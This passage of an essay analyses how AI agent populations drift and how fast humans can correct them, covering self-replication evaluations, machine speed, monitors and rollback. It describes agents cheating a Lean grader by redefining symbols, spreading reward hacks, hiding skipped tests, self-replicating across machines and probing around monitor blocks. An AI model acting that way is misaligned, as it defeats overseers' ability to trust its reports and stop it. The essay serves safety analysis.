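Breeding can also cause drift if the breeder selects for the wrong thing. Boudry quotes Darwin's observation that people can act only on "external and visible characters". A company choosing among monitoring agents sees their reports and their costs. If an agent that hides skipped tests looks better than one that admits to them, careful selection will spread the dishonest one. The breeder may also be an AI system. A founding system that keeps copying whichever sub-agents have the lowest repair bills is breeding for low bills, whatever its client wanted. A population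 can drift in this way without becoming selfish or power-seeking.

### What models can replicate in late 2026

How long people can control which agents reproduce depends partly on whether agents can copy themselves without help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks this with RepliBench (2025), a set of 20 tests of skills needed for self-replication. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, but by summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The best models did well at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

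The institute had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate or would try to.

Other researchers have tested the whole process instead of its parts. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported that existing systems could already complete it. Palisade Research then published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). According to a summary of the Palisade study, the open models Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 6% to 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it was copying a Qwen model's weights, not its own. In a version where each copy had to start the next one itself, only three of 48 runs produced a working copy.

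In August, the newsletter Import AI (2026) described another study, in which an agent completed the full sequence about 37% of the time when given some ready-made tools for the copying step. Anthropic published further results in October. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, a large open model, copied itself to all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't carry them out in sequence.

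Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Models of that size could run on cheap household devices. They think a model replicating on these devices might take days to double in number but would be hard to shut down, because it would have no central point to switch off.

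Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, warned on X against confusing speculation with demonstrated ability. Nolan reports that he objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines needed no password. The experiment does show that a model anyone can download can carry out the whole sequence when the obstacles are low, but Kurtzer is right that it does not show that a model would or could spread across well-defended machines.

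A population grows only if each agent leaves, on average, more than one working copy before it stops running. An agent would need at least 17 attempts to do this at a 6% success rate, as in Palisade's chained runs, but only two at 81%. Models in late 2026 are therefore close to sustaining a population under easy conditions, but these studies didn't run long enough to show whether selection changed the agents' aims.

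### When copying makes a population stray

Selection is a weak cause of drift among human institutions, because they seldom found others and the ones they found resemble them too little for selection to have much effect. It is weaker still among agents that can't copy themselves and whose founder copies one tested version exactly. But selection would be a stronger cause of drift among agents than among institutions if the founder kept choosing which variants to copy by a measure that departed from the agents' purpose, such as low repair bills.

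Agents that copy themselves, pass on their differences and compete for computing power are more likely than human institutions to drift through selection, because if one agent loses a restraint, its copies can spread that loss through the whole population. They would be less likely than institutions to drift this way if something outside the agents blocked every altered copy, or if resets covered every agent and its notes before the faster copiers had spread.

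## Machine speed and the time left for correction

Whether a founder can reset a straying agent in time depends on how much the agent does before anyone notices. In an institution, the staff and the people who check on them work at about the same speed. A built agent can take thousands of steps between its supervisors' meetings, so a review schedule that works for a water trust may be far too slow for an agent.

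### Why more staff don't think faster

Suppose the trust has 300 inspection reports to read, and each takes an hour. One engineer needs 300 hours, and ten need 30 because they can read in parallel. Now suppose one engineer must find out why the water is cloudy. She tests the filters to decide which pump to open, then uses what she finds there to decide which valve to check. This work is serial, meaning that each step depends on the one before, so nine more engineers can't help her choose the valve until she has opened the pump.

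Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, describes the limit. If n workers can share out a fraction p of a job, and one of them must do the rest alone, they finish it faster than a single worker by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / n).

Ten workers who can share out 90% of a job finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one worker, and adding more workers can never make it more than ten times as fast. Real organizations do worse, because people also spend time briefing one another. An institution can therefore do far more work than any of its members, but it can't get through a series of decisions that each depend on the last much faster than one member can.

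The founder of a built agent can run many copies in parallel, and each copy can also take its next step sooner than a person could. In the 30 days between two monthly council meetings, an agent that acts every ten seconds takes about 259,000 steps, while a manager who makes 40 decisions each working day makes about 800.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a study from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time.

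The advantage shrinks when the agent has to wait for something to happen in the physical world. A contractor takes a week to replace a water main whether a person or an agent booked him. Speed matters most for actions that happen inside computers, such as payments, orders and changes to settings.

### Drift per decision and drift per day

An agent that acts faster than a human office can drift faster even if its individual decisions are no worse. Suppose each decision has a one in 100,000 chance of starting a lasting misreading of the founder's purpose, perhaps through a careless summary. An office that makes 1,000 decisions a day will start one such misreading every 100 days on average. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a minute will start one every 100 minutes, or 1,440 times as often.

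Working faster brings drift sooner only when the drift comes from the agent's own steps. It doesn't hasten drift caused by outside changes, such as a river running low. A founder should therefore schedule some resets by the number of decisions and some reviews by the calendar. The agent can also use its speed to reduce its drift per decision. For example, it could reread the founder's instructions before every payment, which a human office would not have time to do.

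Harm before correction is a separate quantity:

off-purpose actions before a stop = actions per unit of time × share off-purpose × time until someone notices and stops them.

If 1% of the office's 1,000 daily decisions are off-purpose and a reviewer stops them after 90 days, the office will have made 900 such decisions. At the same rate of error, the agent makes 900 in 90 minutes. If its reviewer also took 90 days to stop them, it would make about 1.3 million.

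The formula applies whether off-purpose actions come from misspecification or from drift. If the share of off-purpose actions changes over time, using the average share gives the right total. For example, an agent that drifts steadily from a 0% share to a 2% share over the 90 minutes also takes 900 off-purpose actions.

The damage depends on what each action does as well as on how many there are. Nine hundred overpayments of £2 cost the trust £1,800, which it can ask the contractors to return, while a single order to stop disinfecting the water could make the whole town ill. A founder can reduce the damage by shortening the time it takes to stop the agent, limiting how much harm each action can do, or making the agent act more slowly.

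### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A human-founded institution can also act at machine speed if it hands its decisions to software. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, let software decide how to handle its customers' orders, and on August 1, 2012 a fault in that software cost the firm more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

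Knight had eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of them but missed the eighth, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, it sent out small orders continuously, without checking whether the customers' orders were already complete.

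In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, some in shares it had bought and some in shares it had sold without owning. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

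The engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This switched on the old function there as well and made the problem worse.

Knight's software went wrong that morning because a setting had taken on a new meaning, much as the water program would go wrong in a drought that its table didn't cover. The firm's aims had not changed. People noticed a problem soon after the market opened, but they had no quick way to stop it. A slower firm with the same careless habits would have had time to find the missing code after a few bad trades.

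### A shortcut that spread in 27 minutes

The whistleblowers at Google DeepMind's simulated mathematics conference could not enforce the rules, and the experiment left little time for anyone to help them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how a hundred agents, all running on the model Gemini 3.1 Pro, tried to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Their prompts forbade cheating. When a proof passed the automatic grader, the system put it in a library that every agent could read and closed that problem to the other agents.

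After 57 minutes, the agents had properly solved 37 problems. Then one agent, prover-theta, discovered that the grader would let it redefine the symbols in a statement, so it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing the text. Other agents found the false proofs in the library, worked out the method and copied it. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

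Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that about 9% of the agents used the shortcut readily, another 5% refused at first and then joined in, some 24% objected, and 62% never noticed it. The 5% who changed their minds are the clearest case of drift. One agent concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff because others had cheated without consequences. Each false proof also left the honest agents with one fewer problem to solve, so they lost out by waiting.

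The objectors acted quickly. One confirmed the flaw with a test, warned everyone on the public message board and sent the organizers a bug report. But the organizers didn't read their feedback channel until the run was over, and no agent could remove a false proof from the library. In terms of the formula, some agents noticed within minutes, but nobody stopped the cheating before the problems ran out.

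A crude automatic check might have done so. The agents solved a problem about every 92 seconds before the discovery and every 48 seconds after it, although the remaining problems were presumably harder. A rule that paused the conference when progress suddenly doubled could have worked without any analysis of the mathematics. Such a rule is easy to propose in hindsight, and a real breakthrough would also trigger it, but a short pause would have done little harm.

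According to The Next Web, the behavior recurred in independent runs. But the agents were racing one another under a flawed grader, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would cheat in ordinary work.

### Can the checks be as fast as the agent?

Speed can help a monitor as much as the agent it watches. A monitoring program can check each action before the agent carries it out, so it can stop the agent almost immediately when it recognizes a fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervision must happen during the work, because people who review only the results miss many of an agent's errors.

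Knight's own records show that a fast stop was practical. One of its trading groups automatically shut down some strategies if they lost too much money. The account that took on the unwanted positions on August 1 had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. SEC rules already required brokers to have automatic limits for the whole firm, and Knight's lack of them was one of the violations the regulator found.

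Monitoring a built agent is harder, because not all off-purpose actions show up as a number above a limit. The monitor also has to catch nearly all of them. Suppose it blocks 99% of the agent's off-purpose actions and a person reviews the rest once a week. If the agent attempts ten such actions a minute, one gets through every ten minutes. That adds up to about 1,000 in a week, slightly more than the office made in 90 days. Even more would get through if the monitor had the same fault as the agent.

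The monitor must also be able to stop the agent without waiting for a person. Pistillo and colleagues divide the time to a stop into three delays: from the action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In one case OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI did not end the run for another two and a half hours. An agent taking ten off-purpose actions a minute would have taken about 180 before the review began and 1,500 more before the stop, so flagging it sooner would have prevented few of them.

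Blocking single actions may not be enough either. Pistillo and colleagues note that most blocking monitors stop one action at a time, so the agent can keep looking for a way around the block. A monitor that shut the agent down after several blocked attempts would end the search, but it would also interrupt legitimate work more often.

Agents in a group may copy another agent's action even after the monitor has rejected it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in their team's shared record, 59 went on to cheat, although the record marked nearly all the cheats as rejected. A monitor for a team therefore needs to reject cheats and also hide them from the other agents.

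Vaid also found that warnings and fresh starts reduced cheating. When one agent in a team cheated, 61 of 80 teammates also cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one honest warning, and two did after a second. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had seen no cheat. Rates varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

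A rollback to an earlier state can undo what a monitor misses. Knight's engineers tried a form of rollback but made things worse because they had not identified the faulty version. A founder should practice a rollback before needing one. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when agents work in unfamiliar settings or take irreversible actions. For example, a rollback cannot recover water that people have already drunk, although a bank may be able to recall a payment.

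One answer is to let the agent take reversible actions at full speed, under an automatic monitor, and make it wait for a person's approval before it does anything irreversible. If one in 100,000 of the agent's decisions is irreversible, a person would have about 14 to review each day. That is manageable if the system can identify these decisions and the person thinks carefully about each one.

### How much AI-run research people still check

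AI developers have this problem with their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the possible end point, recursive self-improvement, at which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic has not reached this point. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are uncertain how well their alignment methods work.

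People already read very little of what research agents do. Pistillo and colleagues collected figures published by Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work each week, and people reviewed about 50, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts, flagged or not. OpenAI's figures, published in March, imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions went to a person for review.

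These shares are less alarming than they sound, because the automated filters are meant to pick out the worst cases. According to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), Anthropic's monitors also check actions on its most-used internal platform before agents carry them out. But the human reviewers depend on the filters to select the right 50 transcripts, and Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the summaries and human reviews that follow a flag. A serious incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. If one produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, clearing them at 50 a week would take nearly two years, although a company would surely add reviewers in an emergency.

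People keep more control over the largest decisions. They still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to release a model. Anthropic reported no category of research in which Claude worked fully autonomously. But the share of the company's research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work while people supervise and approve the results.

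Approval is a weak check if people just accept what the agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents had secret instructions to favor one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), when agents produce more than people can check, reviewers come to trust the automated output too much, tire of repeated requests and may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing reviewers by planting faulty proposals and counting how many they reject, much as airport security staff face images of fake weapons on their X-ray screens.

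The companies also have a strong reason to review less. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. Removing all that waiting would make the sessions up to five times as fast, so a company that kept its reviews could fall behind one that dropped them. In the opinion article *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) argues that the leading companies intend to leave people mainly reading reports written by AI systems, because people don't have enough attention to watch so many agents.

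Faster research also leaves less time to examine each successor. Suppose an audit of a new model takes four months. If the next model comes a year later, developers can correct any flaw the auditors find before handing over to it. If the next model comes after three months, the flawed model will have helped to train it before the audit ends. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, probably with help from AI. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access similar to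 that of its own risk assessors.

### What speed changes

An agent built by AI systems works faster than a human institution, so it takes many more steps in a day. When drift is caused by the agent's own steps, this makes it more likely on any given day, though speed alone doesn't make it more likely in any one decision. Speed also makes drift more likely to do a great deal of harm before anyone corrects it, as long as correction has to wait for people.

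The judgment about harm would reverse if an independent monitor could stop the agent as fast as it acts, a tested rollback could undo what the monitor missed, and a person properly examined irreversible actions before the agent took them. The agent could then do less work outside its purpose before being stopped than an institution whose trustees meet four times a year. The judgment about daily drift would reverse if the founder limited the agent to an office's pace, or if the agent used enough of its extra speed to check its own decisions.
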